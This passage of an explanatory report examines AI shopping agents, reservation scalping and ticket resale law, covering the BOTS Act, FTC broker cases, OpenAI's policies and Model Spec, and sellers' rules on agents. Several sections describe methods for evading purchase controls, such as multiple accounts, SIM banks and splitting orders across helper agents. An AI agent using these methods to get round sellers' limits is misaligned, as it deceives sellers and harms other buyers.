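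This problem seems to be concentrated in a small share of restaurants. In Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*, a Resy representative said it affected less than 2% of the restaurants on the platform, but affected those badly. A reseller would struggle to find customers for tables at most of the others.

Resellers may also leave tables empty. Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* reports that from April to October 2024, bots and brokers failed to turn up four times as often as Resy's users in general, and cancelled within 24 hours of the meal twice as often. The owners of Don Angie, a 50-seat New York restaurant, said that unsold bookings became no-shows, often too late for them to fill the table. Fox Business also describes a resale marketplace that stops sellers from adding listings if they sell fewer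 than half of their bookings, and bans them if they sell fewer than a quarter. A seller could fail to sell almost half of their bookings without penalty. Sellers presumably cancel some of these in time for someone else to book the table, but they have little reason to hurry if the booking was free.

Resy's figures combine bots and brokers, so they don't show how often a table goes empty when a bot books it for its owner's own dinner. They also predate the personal agents of 2026. If Signorelli's experience is typical, those agents have a cancellation problem too. An agent makes reserving a table so easy that a user might have it book three restaurants for Friday and choose between them on the day. The two restaurants not chosen are hardly better off than if a reseller had booked the tables.

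Resale usually does more harm, then, mainly because it brings in more competitors and gives each of them a reason to take more. But much of the complaint against constantly checking for open tables also applies to people who want to eat at the restaurant, because a restaurant that dislikes hundreds of checks an hour has the same reason to object to theirs.

The distinction may also become harder to draw in practice. After New York restricted the resale of reservations, the marketplace Appointment Trader planned to test the law with AI, according to Columbia News Service. To a customer, paying a company to find a table can feel the same as paying for one it has already found. But a company that holds tables before it has customers for them may leave them empty.

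### Does an unenforced limit still bind?

Sellers often post purchase limits but do little to enforce them. This makes it tempting to treat the limits as optional, especially when the website doesn't block a second account.

Heath thinks that a good competitor keeps to the rules even when the referee isn't looking, and that companies should obey regulations even when breaking them would be profitable. A purchase limit isn't a regulation, so the duty to respect it comes instead from honesty and from fairness to other buyers. A buyer who uses a cousin's account to get past the limit misleads the seller about who the customer is. Other buyers kept to the limit of four tickets although they might have liked six, and the person with ten accounts profits from their restraint.

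Businesses that enforce their rules weakly also tend to have reasons other than indifference. The manager at Double Chicken Please said that staff often suspected a booking but didn't cancel it because they feared turning away a genuine customer. Another New York restaurateur told Fox Business that she had to hire extra people to check bookings every day. Double Chicken Please later started charging $2.50 a head to book, checking identity documents at the door and stopping guests from holding several bookings within a set period. It saw fewer fraudulent reservations, but not every restaurant wants to ask its guests for identification.

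Some limits do lapse. If a shop posts "two per customer" during a shortage and leaves the sign up after the shelves are full, taking three wrongs nobody. A seller may also knowingly let a particular customer exceed the limit. A reasonable test is whether the buyer could tell the seller what they are doing. A family that phones a restaurant to ask for three tables for a reunion may well get them, but someone who books the same tables under three names presumably expects that the restaurant would refuse if asked.

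Heath treats "everyone else is cheating" as an excuse at best, never as a justification. It is a fairly good excuse for a fan who has lost out in four sales in a row and borrows a sister's account for a second chance at a pair of seats. It is a poor one for someone who wants forty tickets to resell, because that person could simply stay out of the unfair contest.

### Forty tickets and one dinner

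With a limit of four tickets each, the user who asks for forty through relatives' accounts wants 36 more than the organiser allows. If those 36 would otherwise have gone to people buying four each, nine other buyers go without. The relatives may have agreed to help, but they can't agree on behalf of the organiser or those nine buyers.

Using ten accounts to get round a ticket limit would be wrong even if the user gave all the tickets to friends. The friends would at least want to see the show, and the organiser might have agreed to a group booking, but the user would have evaded the limit instead of asking. If ten relatives each want four tickets for their own households, there really are ten customers, and nobody is being deceived even if one person's agent places all ten orders. What matters is whether one buyer is pretending to be ten, not how many accounts or tickets are involved.

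A diner whose agent watches a booking site day and night deceives no one and takes only one table. This is much closer to setting an alarm than to booking under a made-up name, although it does put people who have to sleep at a disadvantage. The diner can reduce the harm by joining the restaurant's waiting list, having the agent check every few minutes instead of every few seconds, and cancelling promptly if plans change. Checking less often will sometimes lose the diner the table, particularly if other people's agents check more often.

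What the restaurant or its booking service has said also matters. Resy lets people book through ChatGPT, but it clearly objected to the agent that kept looking for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib. A diner who didn't know this was unwelcome has done little wrong. But wanting to eat the dinner doesn't excuse someone who gets banned and has the agent carry on under a friend's name, because that is the same method the person with forty tickets used.

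## What does the law forbid?

Few laws forbid resale as such. The relevant ones mostly forbid circumventing a seller's controls, charging more than face value, or listing a good without the seller's consent. The same act can break one of these rules but not another. Someone who buys four tickets in their own name and resells them at double the price breaks a price cap but not a law against circumvention. Someone who uses ten accounts to buy forty tickets and gives them to friends may break only the law against circumvention. A law that requires the seller's consent can forbid selling a restaurant booking, whatever the price.

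American federal law mainly targets getting around sellers' controls. Ireland caps the price of many resold tickets, and New York requires a restaurant's consent before a website can list its bookings. In England and Wales, people have needed authorisation since 1994 to sell tickets for designated football matches, a rule meant to keep rival fans apart.

### What the BOTS Act covers

The US *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, usually called the BOTS Act, makes it illegal to circumvent a security measure or other technological control on a ticket seller's website. It also restricts the sale of tickets obtained that way.

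The Act covers concerts, plays, sports and similar scheduled events. It applies only if the venue holds more than 200 people, the event is open to the public, and its marketing or ticket sales cross state lines. It therefore doesn't cover a gig in a 150-seat club or an ordinary restaurant dinner. The Act also counts a right to buy a ticket later as a "ticket", which would probably include the code a fan receives after winning a presale lottery.

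The control has to enforce a posted purchase limit or protect "the integrity of posted online ticket purchasing order rules". The Act doesn't define that phrase, which could mean rules about who buys first, such as an online queue, or rules about placing orders in general. In guidance for businesses, the FTC refers more loosely to a seller's "purchasing rules".

The control needn't be sophisticated. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed against the broker Elite Events, gives examples such as a drop-down menu that stops at the ticket limit and a check that each account belongs to a different person. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, agrees that a weak control can be enough, and adds that the Act allows bots that follow the seller's rules.

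The ban on selling tickets obtained through circumvention applies to anyone who took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. It therefore covers a broker who pays other people to buy such tickets, but not a fan who unknowingly buys one and later resells it, unless there were warning signs.

The Act sets no maximum price, and a buyer can break it without planning to resell. It exempts software used in security research or in investigating violations.

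The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the Act. States can seek compensation for their residents, but the Act doesn't give fans who lose out on tickets a right to sue. The FTC can seek civil penalties from people who knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were breaking the law. Its first three cases under the Act, in 2021, ended in settlements totaling $3.7 million.

### The broker that denied using bots

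In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, along with related companies and executives. The FTC alleges that they created or acquired more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts and also used the accounts of friends and relatives. They allegedly paid with thousands of card numbers, disguised their internet addresses, and used banks of SIM cards to receive the codes that Ticketmaster texts to buyers.

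The broker allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit. That averages 5.6 tickets per account, so every order could have looked legitimate on its own. The broker allegedly made $119,227 on those tickets, about $437 each, but only $20,901 on 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen show. That is about $14 each, which must be profit.

The FTC and the judge gave different totals for the broker's ticket purchases, and neither total is a court finding. The FTC announced that the broker had bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year for nearly $57 million, and had resold some of them for about $64 million. The judge, taking the facts from the FTC's complaint, put the number at more than 107,265 tickets over 14 months.

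In July 2025, before the FTC went to court, the broker Key Investment Group (2025) sued to block the agency's case, arguing that Ticketmaster didn't enforce its purchase limits against the company. The broker also argued that it couldn't have broken the BOTS Act because it didn't use bots (The Daily Record, 2026).

In a *Memorandum Opinion* dated 28 April 2026, Chief Judge George Russell of the US District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the FTC's case. Russell pointed out that the Act applies to "any person" and its operative text never mentions bots. People working together could cause the same harm as software. Senators Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Ben Ray Luján, who supported it, had filed a brief taking the same view.

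The broker's constitutional arguments failed too. Russell held that an ordinary person could understand what the Act prohibits. He also rejected an argument from the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. He thought a law about ticket controls was much too narrow for the doctrine to apply.

Russell held that whether the Act applies doesn't depend on how vigorously a ticket seller enforces its policies. But he left open whether Ticketmaster had condoned or encouraged the purchases, which is a question of fact. The broker can still argue that it didn't circumvent anything if it can prove that Ticketmaster deliberately let it exceed the limits.

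At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Russell decided that the alleged conduct would break the law, but the FTC still has to prove that it happened. Judges in other districts may read the Act differently.

### Real people's accounts

The user who wants forty tickets through relatives' accounts has more in common with Elite Events, the Georgia broker. It recruited buyers, called "pullers", and according to the FTC many of its accounts used the pullers' own names, addresses and phone numbers. In November 2024, one of the owners allegedly emailed more than fifty employees and agents, telling them to "buy all we can" for a Tate McRae concert and to use a new account, card number and email address if they had already bought tickets.

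The FTC alleges that Elite Events exceeded the limit at 2,431 events, bought 86,869 tickets to them and made over $3.5 million in profit. The company and its owners settled in 2026. The FTC reports that the proposed order imposes a penalty of more than $10.7 million, of which they will pay $300,000 because they can't afford the rest. The order also forbids them to buy tickets with a payment card in anyone else's name.

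The case suggests that the FTC sees little difference between invented customers and real ones when one buyer directs the purchases, so the relatives' consent would probably not help the user who wants forty tickets. However, the case ended in a settlement, which isn't a court ruling on what the Act means.

The largest case so far began on 15 October 2026, when the Justice Department and the FTC sued REPS & Company, a ticket broker in San Diego, and three of its executives. According to *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026), the agencies allege that REPS had spent more than $1.3 billion on over 18.5 million tickets since 2022 and made at least $120.8 million in profit, about 9% of that spending. Much of the buying was manual. REPS allegedly hired workers in the Philippines and gave them an "Error Bible", a guide to getting past Ticketmaster's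 restrictions.

For a Beyoncé concert in Kansas City, REPS allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets and made $833,323, or $109 a ticket. Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026) quotes the government's claim that REPS harmed consumers who might otherwise have bought those tickets at lower prices. An ethical critic would describe the harm in much the same way. These allegations come from a complaint less than two months old, and no court has tested them.

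### Is a marketplace responsible for what it resells?

The FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster in September 2025. The FTC accuses Ticketmaster of letting brokers circumvent its controls and then earning fees when they resold the tickets on its site. This case relies on the Act's ban on selling, because the FTC doesn't accuse Ticketmaster of circumventing the controls itself. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) puts the resale fees at issue at $3.7 billion between 2019 and 2024.

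The FTC cites an internal review showing that five brokers controlled 6,345 Ticketmaster accounts and held 246,407 tickets. It also alleges that a senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy", and that Ticketmaster rejected an identity check in 2021 because it was "too effective". Ticketmaster gave brokers software, TradeDesk, that let them manage tickets from many accounts on one screen. If the FTC's account is correct, Ticketmaster could see which brokers were exceeding the limits.

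Live Nation argued in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the plaintiffs hadn't adequately alleged that Ticketmaster knew, or should have known, that any particular ticket was illegal. The FTC replied that Ticketmaster hadn't disputed that it could control the illegal purchases. The judge let the case go ahead on 28 September 2026, as Houghton reports in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026).

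Live Nation responds that Congress meant the Act to protect ticket sellers from scalpers, as Houghton describes in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act* (2026). It also argues that holding companies liable when their controls fail may encourage them to drop the controls, since a company that sets no purchase limits has none for anyone to circumvent. This is a fair point about incentives, but it is weaker if a company knew its controls were failing and preferred not to fix them.

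A Senate bill, S. 196, would reduce this problem by requiring online ticket sellers to have controls. It would also expressly ban automated purchasing that gets around those controls, according to *Senate Report 119-57*.

Both sides have claimed support from the Maryland ruling, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid*. The FTC has to show in one case that the broker Key Investment Group got around Ticketmaster's controls, and it wants to show in the other that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers do so. Both claims can be true, because a company can set up controls and ignore brokers who get around them. But the more Ticketmaster tolerated the brokers, the more easily they can argue that they had permission.

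The case is far from a final ruling. In November 2026, the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike 10 of Live Nation's 12 remaining defences. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation has asked for October.

### Restaurant bookings in New York

New York State's *Restaurant reservation anti-piracy act*, now *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 391-W*, took effect on 17 February 2025. It bars third-party reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's bookings without a written agreement with the restaurant. Even a website that gave bookings away would need this agreement.

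The penalty is up to $1,000 for each violation. For reservation services, each restaurant counts as a separate violation each day, according to FindLaw's text of *Unauthorized restaurant reservations*. A service that listed tables at 50 restaurants for 30 days without permission could owe $1.5 million.

It is less clear whether a personal agent counts as a reservation service. The definition in Counsel Stack's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations* includes any website, app or other internet service that offers or arranges restaurant reservations for a customer, and a personal agent does arrange them. But an agent that books one table for its own user doesn't obviously list, advertise, promote or sell anything. Its developer would face more legal risk if it advertised tables at a named restaurant without that restaurant's agreement. ChatGPT's booking feature avoids much of this risk by booking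 through established services such as OpenTable and Resy.

A user who books every Friday table to sell the bookings will probably need an online marketplace to find customers. The marketplace breaks the law if it lists the bookings without the restaurant's agreement. The user may be liable too, because the penalty also applies to anyone who "causes another person to violate" the law. The law would probably not cover selling one booking privately to a colleague, since no internet service lists the table.

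Tickets come under separate New York laws, which license people who resell as a business and ban software that bypasses purchase limits.

### Price caps and ticket software in Europe

Ireland's Sale of Tickets Act 2021 makes it an offence to resell a ticket above its original price if the event or venue has been designated. Venues that hold at least 1,000 people can qualify. The maximum penalties include a €100,000 fine and two years in prison.

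A cap on resale prices is fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare a listing with the original price and doesn't have to trace accounts or software. It also treats very different sellers alike, so neither a broker nor a fan with flu can list a ticket at double the original price.

The British government announced a similar plan in November 2025. It would ban reselling tickets for more than their original cost, including unavoidable fees, and limit the service charges that resale sites can add. People couldn't resell more tickets than they were entitled to buy in the original sale. Resale sites that broke the rules could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The announcement didn't change the law, because the cap needs an Act of Parliament.

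In Britain, regulations from 2018 make it an offence to use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows if the aim is financial gain. This is narrower than the BOTS Act because it doesn't apply to someone who buys by hand or wants the extra tickets for friends.

Buying by hand under false names can still be fraud. In 2020, a court in Leeds convicted two ticket resellers, Peter Hunter and David Smith, of fraudulent trading and sent both to prison. They had used many identities as well as bots, and sold tickets without telling customers that organisers might refuse them entry.

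A 2019 European Union directive, which has applied since May 2022, bans traders from reselling event tickets to consumers if the traders used automated means to get round a limit on how many tickets a person can buy or "any other rules applicable to the purchase". National authorities enforce the ban, and member states can add stricter rules, as Ireland has with its cap on resale prices.

The rule covers only traders, meaning people who sell in the course of a business. In 2018, the EU's highest court considered the case of a woman in Bulgaria who had eight listings on a sales website. It held that hoping for a profit, or posting several listings at once, doesn't by itself make someone a trader. A user who sells four tickets once is therefore unlikely to be a trader, but someone who does so every month may well be.

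Using an agent could change the legal position in Britain and the EU. The argument that failed in Maryland, that people did the buying by hand, would be a defence to the European rule and the British regulations. A reseller who replaces hired buyers with a personal agent gives up that defence. The European rule also refers to other purchase rules, so if a ticket site bans automated buyers, a trader whose agent bought only four tickets might break the European rule by reselling them.

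### Goods outside the ticket laws

None of these ticket or restaurant laws covers trainers, trading cards or games consoles. In the United States, the Stopping Grinch Bots Act would extend the approach of the BOTS Act to online retail in general, but none of the versions introduced in Congress in 2018, 2019 and 2021 passed. A similar bill for games consoles also failed in Britain, where a member of Parliament proposed it in 2021 after resellers had bought much of the first stock of the PlayStation 5.

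Someone who buys a genuine product generally owns it and may resell it at any price, with some exceptions for imports and trademarks. A ticket, by contrast, is usually only permission to enter a venue on conditions the organiser sets, which is partly why the organiser can cancel it if it is resold.

Other laws still apply. Someone who uses stolen payment cards or fake customer identities to buy consoles may commit fraud. Many American states also limit price rises on essential goods during a declared emergency, which could cover medicine or hand sanitiser but not a collectible card. A user who buys discounted toys and sells them in another shop breaks none of these laws.

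### When the website refuses the agent

An agent's visit to a website can be illegal even if the purchase it makes there is legal. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that could shop through a user's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that it had told Perplexity to stop and that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permission as its user.

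In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The users' permission was not enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans access to a computer without authorisation.

An earlier case had the same outcome. Power Ventures, a start-up, let people manage several social networks in one place, and Facebook users gave it access to their accounts. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but it carried on. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power Ventures had acted without authorisation when it did so. In 2022, however, the same court held in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ that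 collecting public profiles probably didn't break the Act. An agent that reads a restaurant's public page is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that signs in to a customer's account.

Perplexity appealed against the injunction, and the Ninth Circuit put it on hold later in March. A preliminary injunction is only a judgement about who will probably win. The ruling is still a serious risk for developers, because its reasoning doesn't depend on resale, purchase limits or harm to other buyers. If a diner's agent keeps signing in to a booking service after the service has told the agent's developer to stay away, the developer could face the same claim as the developer of a reseller's agent.

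The proposed AI AGENT Act would require large platforms to admit agents that users have authorised. This would help a diner who uses an agent to book one table, if the booking service is large enough for the Act to apply. But platforms might still be allowed to limit how many tickets an agent can buy, just as a shop can limit how many items each customer buys.

### Could the agent's developer be liable?

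Amazon sued Perplexity over how its agent entered Amazon's website, so a developer can face a claim of this kind. It is harder to establish that a developer is liable for what a user buys.

The ban on circumvention in the BOTS Act applies to "any person", which could include an agent's developer. Suppose a user asks for forty tickets, and the agent opens ten accounts, enters relatives' names and collects the verification codes. The developer's system chose that method and carried it out. A court could decide that only the user circumvented the limit, much as it might blame a driver rather than a carmaker, but it would be risky for the developer to rely on that. A carmaker isn't operating the car at the time, whereas the agent runs on its developer's computers and under its developer's rules.

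The developer's legal position is stronger if the user opens the accounts and only asks the agent to complete one order in each. It is stronger still if the user spreads the orders over different days or different agents, because the developer then has no sign that they are connected. The ban on circumvention doesn't mention knowledge, but civil penalties require knowledge.

Some ordinary features of personal agents also resemble the methods in the FTC's complaints. Muse can pay with single-use card numbers, and Dots works from its own cloud computer, so a ticket site may not see the customer's usual card or internet address. These features exist mainly for security and convenience, and using them to buy two tickets doesn't circumvent any limit. But they could make counting cards or addresses a much less useful way for a site to enforce its limits.

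The ban on selling wouldn't normally apply to the developer, who doesn't sell the tickets. That could change if the agent also writes the listing, negotiates with buyers and earns the developer a cut. The Live Nation case may show how far "sell or offer to sell" extends beyond the ticket's owner. If running a marketplace counts as selling, a developer that profits from resales might count as a seller too. The developer's ability to control the purchase would then matter, because under the Act that ability is enough for liability even without knowledge of the violation.

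A House bill (US House of Representatives, 2025) could widen the risk by covering anyone who will "use or cause to be used" an application that circumvents posted rules to buy tickets automatically. A company that hires someone to run a bot plainly causes its use, but it is less clear that a developer causes every use its customers make of a general tool. The reference to posted rules is perhaps more troubling for developers, since a ticket site could post a rule against all outside agents.

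For now, the user is the most clearly responsible party. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can make a contract for the person using it even if nobody reviews the deal. So a user can't normally get out of a purchase by saying that the agent made it. The user's liability doesn't protect the developer, because both can be liable for the same breach.

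### How the six requests fare

The table assumes that the user gives the agent accurate instructions and that the tickets are for a large concert. For requests that involve resale, the table covers both the purchase and the sale. A purchase labeled "lawful" may still break a company's terms.

| Request | US federal law | New York law | UK law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tickets, hoping to go | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful; the planned cap would limit any resale price | Lawful; Ireland caps the resale price for designated events |
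| Four tickets in the user's own name, listed at double | Lawful | A regular reseller may need a licence | The planned cap would forbid the price | Usually no breach of the EU rule; Ireland forbids the price for designated events |
| Forty tickets through relatives' accounts | Very likely illegal | Probably also breaks the state's ban on ticket software | An offence when an agent does the buying for profit; possibly fraud | Resale illegal if the user is a trader |
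| Every Friday table, to sell the bookings | No specific ban | Illegal for a website to list them without the restaurant's agreement; the user may share liability | No specific ban; false names may be fraud | No specific EU ban |
| Discounted toys, to sell elsewhere | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| One table, after watching day and night | Lawful unless the agent signs in after the site has refused it | Probably outside the reservation law | No specific ban; laws on computer access may apply after a refusal | No specific EU ban; national laws on computer access may apply |

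## What do AI developers and selling platforms allow agents to do?

A lawful purchase can still break a company's rules. An agent's developer decides what the agent may attempt, and the seller decides whether to deal with it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and Dots, bans fraud and lawbreaking in its usage policies but doesn't specifically ban buying for resale. Sellers have been writing rules about agents. Most of these rules depend on who or what is buying, and very few depend on what happens to the goods afterwards.

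### What OpenAI forbids its customers to do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention scalping, resale or bulk buying. They ban "circumventing our safeguards", but this covers OpenAI's safeguards, not a ticket site's. Users have to infer whether resale is acceptable from general bans on illicit activities, fraud, deceit, impersonation and breaching other people's systems.

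Several of these bans apply to the user's request to buy forty tickets through relatives' accounts. The purchase is very likely illegal in the United States, which makes it an illicit activity. Even if the relatives' consent means the user isn't impersonating them, the order still deceives the organiser about who is buying. So the request would probably break OpenAI's policies even in a country with no law about ticket limits.

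None of the bans clearly covers buying four tickets in the user's own name. The user deceives nobody and, in most places, breaks no law. In Ireland, however, listing the tickets at double the price is an offence if the event is designated. An agent that only buys the tickets doesn't commit that offence, but it helps the user commit it if it also writes the listing.

OpenAI's rules don't mention resale, but that doesn't mean the company approves of it. OpenAI tells users that its rules don't replace their ethical obligations, and it can withdraw access from people who break the rules.

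OpenAI's ban on using its services to interfere with people's ability to "access critical services" relates more directly to the ethical arguments about scarce goods. Hospital appointments are clearly critical services and visa interviews may be, but restaurant tables are not. OpenAI also requires human review when software automates high-stakes steps in medicine, migration or essential government services. That requirement would do little to stop a reseller of visa appointments, who could review and approve each booking.

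OpenAI's separate contract for business customers, as of June 2025, forbade them to use its services in ways that violate the law or other people's rights. This protects event organisers better than it protects other fans, because an organiser who sells tickets on condition that nobody buys more than four has a contractual right to enforce that limit, while a fan who misses out had no right to a ticket.

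OpenAI also has separate rules for merchants who sell through ChatGPT. Its *Commerce policies* (2026) exclude counterfeits, stolen goods and items without clear provenance, among many other things, but set no limit on markups. The only tickets they mention are cruise tickets, which are listed with charter flights and timeshares as travel services whose customers often dispute charges. A merchant who described limited-edition trainers honestly could apparently list them at twice the original price, although OpenAI reserves the right to remove any listing.

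### What OpenAI wants its models to do

The usage policies apply to customers, while a public document called the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It made the change because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

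The Spec ranks instructions by authority. In the previous version (OpenAI, 2025), root rules come first and nobody can override them. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build on its models, instructions from users, and weak defaults called guidelines. A model should do what a user asks unless a higher-ranked instruction conflicts with it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged, with more emphasis at root level on not breaking applicable laws.

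So the user who wants forty tickets can't authorise the model to ignore the law. Mowshowitz also reports a new note that a model shouldn't get round restrictions or prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. That could rule out giving ten helper agents an order for four tickets each, so that none exceeds the limit. But the note may concern only restrictions on the model itself. If so, it wouldn't apply to a shop's purchase limit, and the main obstacle would be the law.

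The four tickets are a harder case because the relevant passages support different answers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the people affected and following relevant social norms. One foreseeable consequence is that another fan will miss out. Many people also think there is a norm against scalping, though it is much weaker when the organiser already charges as much as buyers will pay.

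However, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI sets firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz notes that the principle of controlling and communicating side effects has moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. If a fan missing out on tickets counts as a side effect, a user could tell the agent to buy them anyway.

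*Our approach to the Model Spec* gives OpenAI's principled reason for leaving such choices to users. If its models obeyed only the instructions that fitted the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Ticket resale shows why that would be awkward, since economists disagree about whether it helps audiences, and philosophers about whether it wrongs anyone.

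Together, these passages suggest that a model should buy the four tickets, perhaps after a warning. Mowshowitz sums up OpenAI's position as telling people when they are about to do something foolish and then letting them do it. A useful warning here would be that the organiser may cancel resold tickets or that a price cap applies, but that protects the user's money, not other fans. The argument for letting people make their own mistakes is much stronger when they bear the consequences themselves than when another fan does.

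The same approach works badly for the restaurant request. Someone who books every Friday table to sell the bookings may do more harm than someone with four concert tickets, but in most places no law specifically forbids the practice. If the restaurant doesn't limit bookings, the user doesn't need false names either. The model would have to rely on its defaults about consequences and social norms, which a determined user may be able to change.

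Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. An agent that tried to act like a decent person might well refuse to take all of a restaurant's reservations, even if doing so were legal. It would also be less predictable than a rule-following agent in the case of the four tickets, because decent people disagree about that case.

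Developers can also limit purchases through product design. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size among the measures they use. These exist mainly to prevent mistakes and the legal disputes that follow. A $1,000 spending limit would also stop an agent from buying forty $100 tickets in one order, but not from making thirty free restaurant bookings.

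### Do agents follow the written rules?

Written rules are only a rough guide to what an agent will do. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested how closely models follow their makers' published guidelines. The researchers wrote 2,360 prompts based on the guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and collected answers from 16 models. Another model graded each answer against the relevant guideline. The study mainly compared each model's answers with its own maker's guidelines, and found "significant and consistent discrepancies".

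That is a good reason not to assume that a ban on fraud will stop every fraudulent purchase. It doesn't give a refusal rate for resale, because the prompts weren't about resale and the models answered in text instead of shopping. The models are also more than a year old, and a judge model can misapply a guideline. Guo and Wolfe (2026) have since released OpenAI's own tests for the Model Spec, which should make it easier to compare successive versions of a model.

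A direct test of resale wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could build a copy of a ticket site with a four-ticket limit and give an agent the same order with different explanations. In one version the user wants to attend, in another the user wants to resell, and in a third the user gives no reason. A fourth version would require ten accounts. The researchers would record whether the agent bought the tickets, asked a question, gave a warning or refused. Comparing the results would show whether the agent was reacting to the plan to resell or to the extra accounts. Each version would be worth running many times, since an agent may respond differently to the same request.

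In early October 2026, a software engineer named Alex Wennerberg spent a week trying out Instinct. More than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay account, so quickly that eBay suspected a break-in. Gazetteer SF reports that eBay removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account. An agent may therefore be able to list goods faster than a marketplace will tolerate. But eBay was reacting to a suspected break-in, and the incident doesn't show what Instinct would do if asked to buy up concert tickets.

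### Which sellers let agents in?

Williams-Sonoma, the American cookware retailer, has one of the strictest rules. In October 2026 it told customers that they could no longer let any agent, assistant or bot use their accounts or buy for them without the company's written permission. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* reports that the terms cover all the group's brands, including Pottery Barn. Automated tools that visit the sites must identify themselves. The company can block an agent even if the customer has authorised it, and it holds customers responsible for everything that happens on their accounts.

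Such terms became more important after an appeals court decided the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity in August 2026. The court ruled that when an AI agent shops for someone, the user, not the AI company, accesses the website. KQED explains that this weakened retailers' ability to use anti-hacking law against agents but left them free to set rules through their terms of service. Developers therefore face less legal risk than they appeared to after the preliminary injunction in March, but a seller can still ban agents in its terms and close the accounts of customers who ignore the ban.

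Other companies have made very different choices. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes a report by The Verge, describes most of the choices in the table.

| Company | What it does about agents | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse; users report blocks on Grok, Instinct and Dots | Whether an outside agent is shopping |
| Delta Air Lines | Stops agents from booking flights for users | Whether an agent is booking |
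| eBay | Bans third-party shopping bots | Whether an outside agent is shopping |
| Williams-Sonoma | Requires written permission | Whether the company has approved the agent |
| Yelp | Admits agents that pay for its data licensing programme | Whether the agent's developer has paid |
| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | Let Muse shop on their sites | Whether the retailer has a deal with the developer |
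| Shopify | Has opened its network of shops to agents | Little beyond using the access it offers |
| Resy | Takes bookings through ChatGPT but bans accounts that use bots | Which software is booking, and how |

None of these rules depends on whether the buyer will resell, and several are unlikely to be meant to prevent resale. An airline ticket carries the passenger's name, so a Delta customer can't simply resell it, and Williams-Sonoma mostly sells pans and furniture that stay in stock. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab, citing security, also block agents from customers' accounts, where there is nothing to resell.

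Commercial interests probably explain much of the rest. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a struggle between shops and the companies behind agents over who will have the direct relationship with the customer. A shop that customers visit only through Muse can't easily show them its own recommendations, and it may fear becoming one supplier among many. Amazon has more to lose from this than a small Shopify merchant, who may be glad of any new customer.

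Rules like these are bad at separating resellers from other buyers. Williams-Sonoma turns away an agent trying to buy one saucepan for its user's kitchen. Best Buy allows Muse, and would need a separate purchase limit to stop a Muse user from buying six consoles to resell. A ban on agents also doesn't affect resellers who click by hand or pay other people to do it.

When an artist uses Ticketmaster's Face Value Exchange, resale is unprofitable whether a person or an agent bought the ticket. Ticketmaster also limits how many tickets a customer can buy, however they order them.

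Some resale marketplaces welcome agents. XP, a ticket marketplace in Chicago, lets people buy through Claude and other AI assistants without leaving the conversation. Daniela (2026) explains in *You Can Now Buy Tickets with an AI Agent*, a post on XP's own site, that the assistant connects through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI systems to outside services. The assistant can search, choose seats and pay. Users with upgraded access can also have an agent place bids, or buy automatically when a ticket meets conditions they have set. According to the post, the rival marketplace StubHub has a similar connection that only searches, so the customer must finish the purchase on StubHub's website.

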